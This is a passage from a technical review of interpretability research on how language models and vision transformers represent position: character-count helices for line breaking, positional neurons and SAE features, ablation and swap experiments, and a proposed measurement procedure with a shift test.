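Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights aren't public, so outside researchers have tested the findings on open models. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted the newlines. The Gemma 2 models got 71% to 78% right, and Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters got 61% to 68%. GPT-2 got only 12% to 20%, even in its largest version, GPT-2 XL, while the much smaller Pythia-410M got 64%. Sinii and Balagansky conclude that training data probably matters more than size.

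They also trained linear probes to predict the character count at each layer, and applied PCA to the average activations at the best layer.

| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
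| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

Sinii and Balagansky present one result as contrary to Anthropic's. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the count was already very accurate after the first two layers, but none of the open models had its best layer that early. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Gurnee and colleagues also found that the representation sharpened with each of the first four layers, and Llama's best layer, layer 5 of 32, is still early. The models differ more clearly in accuracy, since no open model came close to Haiku's $R^2$ of 0.985.

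A probe's $R^2$ is also a poor predictor of how well a model breaks lines. Pythia-160M has a higher $R^2$ than Gemma 3 4B but predicted only 36% of newlines correctly, while all the tested Gemma 3 models predicted at least 64%. A linear probe can miss a count that a model stores mostly along the curved part of a helix, or detect one that the model hardly uses.

T-Tech's web version of the study measures how the averages along the helix rotate in the plane of the first two components, and finds periods of about 155 characters in Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, close to the line width of 150. As with GPT-2's position vectors, though, PCA can produce such a rotation from a path with no period. The same calculation on a long random walk over 150 positions gives a period of about 180, close to GPT-2's fitted period of 177. The averages in the stronger models do rotate faster than this baseline, and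 in Llama and Qwen3 the rotation almost never reverses. Repeating the measurement at other line widths would show whether the period follows the width.

Haiku's feature families replicate better in other models. In public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, Sinii and Balagansky ranked features by how much their mean activation varied with the character count in the line. Many had hill-shaped tuning curves, such as one in Llama that peaks near 62 characters and one in Gemma that peaks near 69. The peaks of the top 20 features in each model spanned almost the whole line, and these features could reconstruct most of the character-count curve. Sinii and Balagansky did not measure whether the tuning curves widen along the line, as they do in Haiku. GPT-2's features were less orderly and responded mostly near the ends of the line.

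Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, that the count in Llama 3.1 8B was easiest to read at layer 5, where three components captured 96.8% of the variance in its averages. Removing these components greatly increased the model's line-breaking error at every width they tested, but removing three random directions had little or no effect.

A further experiment tested whether a neater helix would improve line breaking. On average, the model's line breaks missed the target width by 13.5 characters. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on newline prediction cut the error to 4.6. Training the same kind of weights to move layer 5's activations toward an ideal helix, with no reward for correct newlines, cut it to 7.3. When earlier lines gave the model at least five examples of the width, the two methods' errors differed by only 0.4 characters.

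When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9, so most of the improvement must come from other changes that the training made. This weakens the case that the helix's shape limits how well the model counts. The removal experiment is better evidence that Llama uses the helix than the training result is.

Models may also compare a count with a target in tasks other than line breaking. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as it wrote sentences of a fixed length that had to end in a given word. They found a "countdown subcircuit" that compares the current position with the goal length, using the same geometric arrangement as in the line-breaking study. The model also uses this subcircuit for other tasks, including some where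 it has to infer the length from context. Two of the three authors also worked on the line-breaking study, so this isn't an independent replication, though the model and task are different.

### Brackets, indentation and tables

Besides a count of characters, position can be a token's nesting depth in a program or a cell's row and column in a table. Gurnee and colleagues found Haiku features specialized to particular rows or columns in small tables. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested how far the line-breaking findings extend to such quantities, and to the order of magnitude of numbers, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B.

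For each quantity, they trained probes, applied PCA to the average activation at each value, and looked at the 20 SAE features that varied most. They called a feature selective if its selectivity ratio was above 3. The last two columns cover only the Gemma models.

| Quantity | Best probe score on new data | Components for 90% of variance | Selective features out of 20 (2B, 9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
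| Bracket depth | 53–57% correct | 1 | 15, 9 |
| Table column | 98–100% correct | 1 | not reported |
| Indentation level | 94–95% correct | 2–3 | 7, 8 |
| Table row | 75–82% correct | 3–4 | 8, 10 |
| Size of a number | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 | 12, 10 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that bracket depth and table column lie on one-dimensional curves, as character counts do, and that features tile the bracket curve like place cells. The evidence for brackets is weak. In Gemma 2 2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical and only depth 0 stands apart, so a single component would capture most of the variance even if the model distinguished only between being inside and outside brackets. The probes also overfit, with at least 99% accuracy on training data but little more than 50% on new data. The three features they plot respond to depth 0, to greater depth in general, and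 to the maximum depth, and do not form a series of peaks at intermediate depths.

Number size clearly does not follow this pattern. Several features are selective for it, but their tuning curves are erratic, and none rises or falls steadily as the number grows. A family of selective features is therefore not enough to show that a model represents a quantity in order.

Bassi and Tomar propose that a quantity forms a clean one-dimensional curve when the model can compute it from the current token alone. Character counts are a counterexample, because they depend on every token since the last newline and still form a smooth curve in Haiku and Llama. Table columns may not fit the proposal either, because the same separator symbol appears in every column.

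They also measured how much each attention head rearranges the averages, as boundary heads do in Haiku. The strongest rearrangement of indentation levels was two to four times larger in Qwen3 than in the Gemma models, and it kept the levels in order. For number size, Qwen3's heads rearranged the averages almost as much but scrambled the order. Neither result shows that a model uses a boundary head, because boundary heads align one quantity with another and this analysis involves only one.

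Finally, Bassi and Tomar took three directions that separate the values and replaced a token's activation along those directions with the activation from a token with a different value. For indentation in Gemma 2 2B, probe accuracy fell from 93% to 43%, while replacing three random directions made no difference. Results for the other quantities were similar. Some drop is almost guaranteed, because the averages differ most along these directions and the probe has to rely on those differences. They note that the test shows where the information is, but not whether the model uses it to write text.

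### Why automatic descriptions miss these features

Researchers often label SAE features automatically, by giving a language model the passages that activate a feature most and asking what those passages have in common. Sinii and Balagansky found that the labels for their line-position features often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in tracking position. They didn't report the rate at which this happened.

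The passages that activate such a feature, like those that activate a positional neuron, may have only position in common. A distance from the last newline is hard to see in short excerpts and takes arithmetic to confirm, so a model asked for a common theme may fail to find it and pick a coincidence in the wording instead. Bhalla and colleagues describe this problem more generally for curves that many features share. Each feature covers only a fragment of the curve, so a description of one feature alone can miss its meaning or give a false one.

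People can have difficulty identifying positional features by reading examples. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely connected with newlines, but could tell them apart only by measuring them on text wrapped at known widths. One family fires after lines that ended early and encodes how much room was left. This helps predict the next word, which must have been too long to fit. Someone reading only the examples would probably have labeled these "newline" features.

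## Does the model use its positional neurons and features?

A tuning curve shows that a neuron's activation varies with position. A probe can support the stronger claim that position can be decoded from a set of activations. Neither shows that the model uses this information. To test that, a researcher has to change the positional part of the activations and see whether the model's output changes.

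Studies of positional neurons in OPT and GPT-2 established only that the neurons' activations vary with position. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have ablated positional MLP neurons in a language model, by removing or overwriting their activations, to see what changes. The best causal evidence comes from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in image models and from language model experiments that change position information without targeting neurons.

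### Decodable but unused

A model doesn't necessarily use information that a probe can decode from it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports an example in a small transformer trained on strings of brackets, which has to find the most recent bracket that is still open to predict the right closing bracket. A probe could partly decode the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth. Removing the directions that the probe had identified didn't reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. The model instead relied on an attention head that put at least 98% of its weight on the right open bracket, and blocking that attention did reduce accuracy.

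Ablations can also mislead without a comparison, because removing any active part of a model tends to do some damage. Ruscio and colleagues switched off the 52 attention heads in Llama 3.2 1B that attend most to the first token, to see whether these heads explain why attention depends on absolute position. The dependence fell by 8%, but it fell by 17% when they switched off 52 random heads, so the 8% drop doesn't show that the first-token heads are responsible.

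An ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a language model in which later attention heads partly compensated when researchers removed earlier ones. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might be expected to encourage such backups. If ablating a few positional neurons has little effect, the model may not use them, or other parts may have compensated.

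### The argument against key-value memories

Voita and colleagues used positional neurons to question a common account of MLP layers as key-value memories. On this account, a neuron's input weights are a key that matches a pattern in the text, and its output column is a value that raises the scores of plausible next words. The "weather" neuron fits this account well. Strong positional neurons don't seem to fit either part of it, because no text pattern activates them and, according to Voita and colleagues, their output columns don't seem to favor any meaningful set of words.

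The evidence about keys is strong even without ablation, because a pattern in the text can't explain firing ranges that stay the same across very different kinds of text. This applies only to the strongest positional neurons, since a neuron whose firing depends on both position and text could still be a memory for a text pattern, limited to certain positions.

The evidence about values is weaker. Researchers interpret a neuron's output column by multiplying it by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into word scores, as if the neuron wrote directly to the model's output. But a neuron in the second layer of OPT-125M writes to a residual stream that passes through ten more blocks. Those blocks could use its output even if it corresponds to no particular word, or they could not use it at all, and its word scores could look equally meaningless in both cases.

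This method can miss much of what last-layer neurons do. Researchers ablated last-layer neurons in Llama 2 7B by holding them at their average activations, and found some that affect how confident the model is through the final layer normalization. These neurons have large output columns that barely favor any word over another, so the columns alone suggest that they have little effect on predictions.

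There is some indirect evidence that positional neurons affect a model's output. Training adjusts a neuron's input weights according to the neuron's effect on the prediction error, so it wouldn't tune a neuron that had no effect. The ten oscillatory neurons in OPT-125M's second layer have evenly shifted firing ranges, which would be a strange coincidence if the neurons had never affected the model's predictions. The waves themselves are weaker evidence, because a neuron's response can become wavy when the position vectors it receives change. The even spacing doesn't show how large the effect was, or whether it lasted until the end of training.

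Voita and colleagues conclude only that MLP layers can be used in ways the key-value account doesn't cover, and they confirm the account for some other neurons. Even if ten of a layer's 3,072 neurons don't fit the account, it could still hold for most of the rest.

### Positional features in image models

Mannes and colleagues ran the experiments that the language model studies lack. They studied four vision transformers that add a learned position vector to each of an image's 196 patches, much as GPT-2 does for each token. They trained an SAE with 3,840 features on each model's residual stream at the input to the third of 12 blocks. For each patch position, they kept the most row-selective feature and the most column-selective one.

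Many positions shared the same features, so only 20 distinct features remained in the main model, an image classifier, and 18 to 24 in the others. In the main model, 18 of the 20 each cover a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, and the bands tile the grid in order. Shuffling an image's patches left the bands in place, so the features respond to where a patch is and hardly at all to what it shows.

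Mannes and colleagues then zeroed the 20 features and trained a probe to identify each patch's exact position. Its accuracy was 22.9%, compared with 99.7% when they passed the activations through the SAE unchanged and 99.1% when they zeroed random features instead. Accuracy fell as they removed more positional features, to 95.9% after four, 60.5% after eight and 33.2% after 16. Zeroing only the row features made rows much harder to decode but barely affected columns, and zeroing only the column features did the reverse.

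Zeroing random features is a weak control, because most features in these SAEs fire on fewer than 0.5% of patches, while the positional ones fire on 14% to 31%. The researchers therefore also zeroed random features that fired about as often and as strongly as the positional ones, and position remained as easy to decode as before.

Some of the lost information was never in the features, because the first experiments discarded the SAE's reconstruction error. When Mannes and colleagues added the error back, so that only the chosen features changed, the probe's accuracy after zeroing those features rose to between 57% and 93%, depending on the model. Position can therefore be decoded from much more than the 20 features.

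To test whether the models use these features, the researchers measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test in which a model names the main object in a photograph. The table gives results for the main model. When they edited features, they kept the SAE's error.

| Edit | Probe accuracy for exact position | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.2% |
| Zero the positional features | 67.2% | 61.5% |
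| Zero random features of similar activity | not reported | 76.6% |
| Swap positional features with the same patch of another image | 99.9% | 80.8% |
| Swap positional features with another patch of the same image | 61.3% | 56.0% |
| Remove the position vectors at the input | 0.6% | 24.9% |
| Shuffle the position vectors at the input | 100% | 28.5% |

The most informative comparison is between the two swaps. Both replace a patch's positional features with real ones, but only the swap within an image gives the patch the wrong position. That swap lowered accuracy by 24.8 percentage points more than the swap between images. The difference was 24.2 and 31.4 points in two other models, and the fourth has no classifier to test. In one photograph, the swap within the image changed the main model's answer from a coffee pot to a water jug, although no pixel had changed. In all three classifiers, false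 position information lowered accuracy more than zeroing the features did.

The last row of the table shows that a probe can decode position even when the model can't use it correctly. After the researchers shuffled the position vectors, each patch still received its own fixed vector, so a newly trained probe could learn which vector belonged to which patch. The model's later layers couldn't relearn the code, so they processed the vectors as if they still marked the original positions, and accuracy fell almost as far as it did without any position vectors.

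These are features of the residual stream, so they combine what the position table, attention and the MLP layers have written there. Mannes and colleagues also ran the main model on normal images and on images with shuffled patches. They measured spatial structure by how closely the similarity between two patches' vectors followed the patches' distance on the grid. Copying the first MLP layer's output from the normal run into the shuffled one restored 80% to 83% of the spatial structure that shuffling had removed from the last block. Outputs from a different image worked just as well, but outputs with scrambled positions did not. This suggests that the first MLP layer writes much of the positional structure that later blocks carry. The experiment doesn't identify the neurons responsible, because the researchers copied the whole layer's output.

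The results may not carry over to language models, which can still infer some order from the causal mask without position vectors. Removing positional features from a language model could therefore do less damage.

### Rotary image models rebuild position

Mannes and colleagues found no comparable features in image models with rotary embeddings (RoPE). The positional features in the four models above had average selectivity ratios between 5.2 and 9.8, while the most selective features in the two rotary models they searched reached only 3.4. The comparison isn't entirely fair because SAEs worked less well on the rotary models. In one of them, the researchers noticeably changed the spatial structure by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, even before they removed any features.

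They therefore edited the rotations directly. Each attention head uses half of its rotations for rows and half for columns, so they could switch off one kind and leave the other. With the row rotations off, a probe could decode a patch's row no better than chance, while column decoding stayed within seven points of normal.

Rotary models could also partly recover from losing positional information. When the researchers switched off all rotations in the first six blocks but left them on in the last six, the later blocks rebuilt 50% to 71% of the lost spatial structure. The models with position vectors never recovered after the researchers zeroed their positional features, because no later block adds position again.

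Some attention heads matter much more after earlier blocks lose their rotations. In one rotary classifier, switching off one head's rotations in the last six blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points. When the first six blocks also had no rotations, the same change lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, more than for any of the other 11 heads. Testing that head only in the intact model would have made it look unimportant. If rotary language models rebuild positional information in a similar way, ablating positional neurons in a single layer may have little effect even if the model normally uses them.

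In a model trained with both position vectors and rotations, a probe could also decode position that the classifier couldn't use well. Removing the rotations raised probe accuracy on exact position from 85.1% to 88.6%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%.

### How precisely does GPT-2 need to know position?

Researchers tested how much the exact position vectors matter in GPT-2 small by averaging them in groups of 5, 10 or 20, so that all the tokens in a group received the same vector. The model's output hardly changed. For example, it still gave the right word a probability of more than 99% on a copying task where the answer depended on the order of nearby words. Performance started to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100.

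GPT-2's previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token just before the current one, also worked normally when ten tokens in a row shared a position vector. The causal mask gave them another source of information. Some heads in the first few blocks spread their attention over the preceding tokens, so what they write to the residual stream depends on which tokens came before. Stopping every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four blocks disrupted the clearest previous-token head, which is in the fifth block, even though the position vectors were intact.

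Averaging the reshaped position signal in the residual stream had a larger effect than averaging the original table. Averaging it in groups of ten just before the third block badly disrupted a previous-token head in that block. The same edit just before the fifth block did little harm to the clearest previous-token head, which by then could combine the outputs of earlier previous-token heads. GPT-2 therefore needs precise relative position, but it can compute it from an averaged table.

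This test reveals little about positional neurons, because averaging the position vectors in small groups barely affects them. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave with a period of 400 tokens. Groups of ten shift each token by at most 4.5 positions, or about 4 degrees of the wave, which changes the input by at most 7% of the wave's amplitude. Groups of 50 can change it by up to 38%. For a neuron that switches on once, groups of ten move the switching point by no more than a few tokens. The model could therefore tolerate small groups even if it used positional neurons heavily. The breakdown at groups of 50 to 100 is what we would expect if the model relies on coarse position, but it doesn't show whether the neurons, the attention heads or both depend on it.

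### Does attention use the waves?

The weights of GPT-2's first attention layer suggest that its preference for nearby tokens comes mostly from a steady slope and hardly at all from the waves. Kamoda and colleagues checked this prediction on ordinary web text. At position 500, one head's average attention closely matched the prediction, with most of the weight on the nearest tokens. Another head instead attended mostly to the current token, because its preference for identical tokens outweighed the effect of position.

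The previous-token heads in the next few blocks also seem to use a slope. Their attention scores rise toward later tokens, and the causal mask removes everything after the current token. The heads give lower scores to tokens that match the current one, so the previous token scores highest.

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) separates the effects of position and content in GPT-2 small's first attention layer. Some heads concentrate on nearby tokens, some spread their attention evenly, and the rest favor recent tokens but also attend to distant ones. These preferences depend mostly on the distance between two tokens and hardly on where they occur in the input. Gibson combined six of the long-range heads into an approximate summary of the recent text and found hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to it, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth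 from American English.

In the first attention layer, position mainly determines how much each earlier token contributes, and the MLP neurons that Gibson studied use the result to detect the kind of text. This layer runs before any MLP neuron fires, so neither analysis shows whether GPT-2 uses its positional neurons. The analyses do make it less likely that the waves in the position table exist for this layer, which leaves the positional neurons as one possible use for them.

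### What ablations in language models cover

When Nandan and colleagues ablated GPT-2 small's universal neurons, some of which are positional, the effect was largest in the first layer. But single-word detectors, which are common in early layers, could account for the entire effect.

The comparison with the remaining neurons is also puzzling, because ablating all the non-universal neurons reportedly changed the predictions very little. If this is right, GPT-2 small can do without about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. A second test that ablated equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons, and treated positional neurons as a separate group, would be much more informative.

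*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) comes closer to ablating neurons by position, but the positions are those of letters within a token. To spell out a word, a model has to recover letters that its input doesn't show separately. The researchers identified the 100 most influential neurons for each letter position in Llama 3 8B and switched them off. Accuracy fell only modestly for the first two letters and more sharply from the third onward. These neurons matter for spelling, but they don't necessarily respond to a token's position in the text.

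Researchers have also changed position information in the residual stream. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing the stored count of characters in a line changed where the model put a line break. This is the best evidence that a language model uses a position-like quantity. Dong and colleagues studied absolute position, which they represented by the average vector at each position. When they removed these averages from the queries and keys of versions of TinyLlama, attention to the first few tokens dropped sharply. In the version without position embeddings, attention also lost its usual preference for nearby tokens.

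Dong and colleagues also used the averages to improve a model's behavior. A model without position embeddings, trained on 2,048-token inputs, did badly on longer ones, where its averages took values that never occurred in training. The researchers replaced the averages in certain layers with ones interpolated from the trained range. Without further training, the model could then process longer texts about as well as with earlier methods for extending input length. This repair is better evidence that the model uses the averages than an intervention that only causes damage, because almost any large change to the activations can make predictions worse. The experiment doesn't show which MLP neurons, if any, help produce the averages.

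### A direct test

The swaps used in image models could also test positional neurons in a language model. For a token at position 300, a researcher could replace the activations of the ten oscillatory neurons in OPT-125M's second layer with their activations at position 300 of another text. This should have almost no effect, since the neurons hardly respond to the text. The researcher could then use activations from a different position instead. If this raised the prediction error much more, the model must depend on the position that the neurons encode.

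The size of the shift matters because these neurons' activation patterns repeat. Shifting by a full period would leave their activations almost the same, while shifting by half a period would change them the most. The researcher would also need to try the same shift on other neurons with similar activity, and to look separately at the predictions most likely to depend on position, since averaging could hide a large effect on a few tokens.

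If the swap had no effect in OPT-125M, the result would be hard to interpret, because later layers can still read position from the position vector in the residual stream. The version that Voita and colleagues trained without position vectors would be a better test. It has step neurons instead of oscillatory ones, so the researcher would have to choose positions on opposite sides of a neuron's switching point. Later layers could still get some information about position from attention, but not from position vectors.

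## When does a high positional score mislead?

A high positional score means that a neuron's activation changed with position in the texts tested, but position may not be the cause. The first token of an input is unusual in several ways, documents tend to open with similar words, and a sentence, a paragraph and the whole input often begin at the same token. The researcher has to change the inputs to fix these problems, because a better formula can't.

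### The first token

Ordinary text can't show whether GPT-2's 105 BOS neurons respond to the BOS token or to its position. A researcher can test this by putting a different token first or by moving BOS to a later position.

Ruscio and colleagues studied attention by moving and replacing the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. In Llama and Mistral, some heads direct most of their attention to BOS. When the researchers moved BOS to the ninth position, the strongest head gave it an average attention weight of 0.92 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.94 in Mistral. When they replaced BOS with an uncommon word in Llama, the weight on the first position fell below 0.05. Attention in these heads mostly follows the token rather than the position. Qwen 2.5 doesn't add BOS, and its strongest head gives nearly all its attention to whatever token comes first.

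The size of the activations depends more on position. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models at the first position. In every model, at least 98% of the tokens produced massive activations there, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions.

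One explanation for the first token's very large activations is that it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. This map turns the token's vector toward a direction $s$. An early MLP layer then adds roughly $\lambda(s\cdot h)^2$ to the affected coordinates, where $h$ is the token's normalized vector and $\lambda$ is large. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the effect mainly to MLP layers, which amplify the token to hundreds or thousands of times the level of other tokens.

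The attention and activation results are compatible because one effect can change without the other. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalization step, its largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but its tendency to concentrate attention on a few tokens hardly changed. A finding about the first token therefore may not hold for every neuron in a model.

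Leaving the first position out of the analysis prevents the worst distortion. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1,000 on the first token and 1 at each position from 513 to 1,024. Its selectivity ratio is about 1,350 with the first token and 4 without it. Voita and colleagues excluded the BOS token when they searched OPT for token detectors, because it caused most of the activations of many neurons.

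Some effects of the first token remain at later positions. Gurnee and colleagues found GPT-2 neurons that respond to the previous token, such as one that fires after a comma. A similar neuron that responds to BOS would fire at the second position of every input. Attention can carry information about the first token much further. When Ruscio and colleagues gave Qwen 300 prompts that differed only in their first token, the identity of that token explained 91% of the variance in the main component of one head's output at the 65th token. If every input starts with the same token, a neuron that depends on this signal will look less variable than it really is.

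### Words that tend to come early

If each input is a single document, a token's position in the input is also its position in the document. A neuron or feature that responds to words that tend to open documents, such as "import" in Python files, then activates more on average at the first positions.

Packing weakens the link between position and the opening words of documents. The researcher joins documents end to end and cuts the result every 2,048 tokens, regardless of document boundaries, so documents can begin at any position. Packing doesn't work if every input starts with a new document and others only fill the remaining space. It also blurs the tuning curve of any neuron that tracks distance from the start of the document.

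Voita and colleagues compared articles, mathematics problems and code, which is another safeguard because the three kinds of text open with different words. Each source needs its own curve. If a neuron fired in the first half of every code file and the second half of every article, an equal mixture of the two would give a flat curve.

Some properties of text change with position in every source. The first token of an input is always new, but many later ones have appeared before, so a neuron that fires on new words would fire less and less along the input in articles, problems and code alike. Random tokens can be used to check for this. Only about 2% of 2,048 tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary repeat an earlier one, so this neuron's activation curve would be almost flat, while a positional neuron's curve should keep its shape. Random text is unlike anything in training, though,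 so a changed curve in a late layer is hard to interpret.

A researcher can also score each neuron on the current token. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) measured how much of a neuron's variance disappears when the position in the sentence is fixed, and separately when the token is fixed. Many of the top-ranked neurons captured position. A neuron that fires only on the word "import" would score 100% on the token and very little on position, even if the word usually comes early.

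The token score has a larger chance bias than the position score because there are many more different tokens than positions. For a neuron unrelated to the token, the token score averages about $(v-1)/(n-1)$, where $v$ is the number of different tokens in the sample and $n$ is the sample's length in tokens. With 50,000 different tokens, this is 1% for a sample of 5 million tokens and 10% for a sample of 500,000.

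In models with a position table, a researcher can scramble the table without changing the text. *Dataset sensitivity in feature matching*, a forum post on SAEs for GPT-2 small, reports that the average activation of SAE features rises and falls along the input. Shuffling the position vectors or setting them to zero removed this pattern, so text alone doesn't produce it. Both edits also made the model's predictions worse, however, and a pattern that depended on the text could also disappear because of the general damage to the model.

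The training text also affects which features an SAE finds. In the same post, 6% to 29% of features matched between SAEs trained on different datasets, compared with about 55% between two SAEs that differed only in random seed. Before attributing a positional feature to the language model, a researcher should look for it in an SAE trained on other text.

### Boundaries that coincide

In ordinary prose, a new paragraph also starts a new sentence, and a new input often starts both. A feature that tracks distance from one of these boundaries will therefore usually correlate with distance from the others. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* handles this overlap in Gemma 2 2B by ranking its tests by the researchers' confidence in them. Distance from the start of the input came first, distance from the last full stop second, and distance from the last newline near the bottom. The reported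 proportions of sentence and paragraph trackers therefore depend partly on this ranking. The researchers also note that a frequently firing feature may mix two related directions in the model, in which case neither label is exactly right.

Sun and colleagues found that massive activations sometimes occur at full stops and newlines as well as at the first token, because full stops and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, as the first token must. A neuron that responds to the direction these activations share could fire at all three, even if its activation doesn't depend on a token's distance from any of them.

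A partial correlation helps to separate two boundaries. It measures how strongly a feature $f$ follows distance from the last newline, $n$, once distance from the last full stop, $s$, is taken into account:

$$\rho_{fn\cdot s}=\frac{\rho_{fn}-\rho_{fs}\,\rho_{ns}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{fs}^2)(1-\rho_{ns}^2)}}.$$

Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.6 with $s$ and 0.45 with $n$, and the two distances have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The feature passes the cutoff of 0.4 for both. But its correlation with $n$ falls to 0.22 after controlling for $s$, while its correlation with $s$ is still 0.48 after controlling for $n$, so it mainly follows sentences.

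Editing the text gives stronger evidence. The researcher can remove the paragraph breaks without changing the sentences, or put each sentence on its own line. The choice of text also matters. In Python code, a full stop often separates the parts of a name, as in "np.array", so distance from it doesn't measure position in a sentence.

### Neurons that need both a position and a token

An MLP neuron can respond to a combination of two signals. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$, which is 1 if $x$ and $y$ are both 1, and 0 if either is 0. If $x$ marks positions 1 to 500 and $y$ marks digits, the neuron fires only on digits in those positions.

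Suppose a neuron fires on every digit within a certain range of positions and on nothing else, and 3% of tokens at every position are digits. On inputs of 2,048 tokens, its selectivity ratio is 4.1, the same as if it fired on every token in the range, so a researcher who looked only at the ratio would miss that it responds only to digits. Mutual information and variance explained understate the effect of position on this neuron. Its mutual information with position is 0.01 nats, well below the 0.05 cutoff that Voita and colleagues used, and position explains only 2% of its variance across all tokens, though it explains all of the variance among digits.

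To find neurons that respond to both position and token, a researcher can list the tokens on which a neuron fires inside its range of positions, compare them with all the tokens there, and draw a separate curve for any group that stands out. This check matters most after the model's input, because attention then mixes positional and token information, as Chughtai and Lau expect.

### Neurons with a second role

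A positional neuron may also respond strongly to something rare. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 at positions 513 to 1,024, plus 30 on one token in a thousand anywhere in the input. Its mutual information with position is still 0.56 nats, because the rare tokens barely affect how often it fires. But position explains only 17% of its variance, and its highest activations all come from the rare tokens. Mutual information and the top examples each show only one of the neuron's two roles.

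The GPT-2 study gives some reason to expect neurons to have second roles. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that seemed to do the same job, including those that respond to BOS, but when they compared the neurons' weights, they found very few true duplicates. They suggest that apparent duplicates may share a common role but have different rare ones, or that the model averages several noisy versions of the same signal. They didn't test which explanation applies to the BOS neurons.

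A researcher can look for a second role by subtracting the tuning curve from each activation and reading the passages with the largest remainders. Gated neurons need separate curves for positive and negative activations. Arora and colleagues describe the signs separately in Llama 3.1 8B, where one neuron activates positively on words indicating importance and negatively on specific concepts or categories. If a gated neuron's activation were +1 on half the tokens in some range of positions, −1 on the other half, and 0 elsewhere, its ordinary tuning curve would be zero everywhere, but the curve for either sign would show the range.

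### Labels from short passages

Automatic labels can miss a feature that tracks position in the input, because short passages don't show how far a token is from the start. Similarly, they often missed line position in Llama and Gemma.

*Dense SAE Latents* shows how much a feature's label depends on the choice of passages. The paper had a model describe a feature from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B using five examples, taken either from one text or from several. Examples from one text led to specific labels, such as a particular rock band or series of novels, while examples from different texts led to vague ones, such as lists of related items. This feature isn't positional, but a positional feature could easily receive the same vague label. A researcher can reduce the problem by giving the labeling model each token's distance from the start of the input, the last newline and the last full stop, and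 testing whether the label predicts activations on new text.

### A measurement procedure

These checks fit into one procedure:

1. Collect full-length inputs from several sources that open differently, and pack the documents so that they begin at different positions. For SAE features, stay within the SAE's training length unless tests show that it works beyond it.
2. Drop the first position. Test neurons that respond to it separately, by moving BOS and by putting other tokens first.
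3. Plot each neuron's tuning curve and the standard deviation around it, with a separate plot for each source.
4. Compute mutual information and variance explained by position, and also the variance explained by the current token.
5. Compare the position scores with a shuffled baseline.
6. For neurons that pass, read the passages that depart most from the curve, and check whether the neuron fires only on certain tokens.
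7. Run a shift test, which moves the text to new positions.

For the baseline, the researcher rotates each text's activations by a random number of positions and recomputes the scores.

GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, so a 5% significance test would pass about 4,900 of them by chance. Ruscio and colleagues used 500 shuffles for each attention head and corrected for the number of heads by limiting the expected share of false positives among the selected heads to 5%. The same number of shuffles would be too few for GPT-2 Medium's neurons, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/501 and about 3,900 neurons would have to reach it before any could pass the correction. If only a few hundred neurons were positional, none would pass.

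A method that takes less compute is to record the highest score of any neuron in each shuffle. If no neuron were positional, the highest real score would exceed the highest scores from 20 shuffles only once in 21 times. A researcher can keep every neuron that scores above all 20 of those scores, with less than a 5% chance of any false positives. Each shuffle must rotate all neurons' activations on a text by the same amount, so that neurons that fire together still do.

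The baseline rules out only chance, so a neuron that detects common opening words would still pass.

### The shift test

To separate the effect of position from the effect of the text, a researcher can put filler in front of the text and run the model again. Every token keeps its neighbors but moves to a later position.

Suppose an oscillatory neuron, like those in the second layer of OPT-125M, fires at positions 1 to 300, 601 to 900, and so on. For comparison, a second neuron fires on the first three tokens of every sentence, a simplified version of a sentence-tracking feature in layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B. The filler is 200 tokens long.

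| Token in the text | Place in its sentence | New position | Absolute neuron | Sentence neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 2nd | 250 | on, stays on | on, stays on |
| 250th | 2nd | 450 | on, turns off | on, stays on |
| 420th | 12th | 620 | off, turns on | off, stays off |
| 500th | 2nd | 700 | off, turns on | on, stays on |

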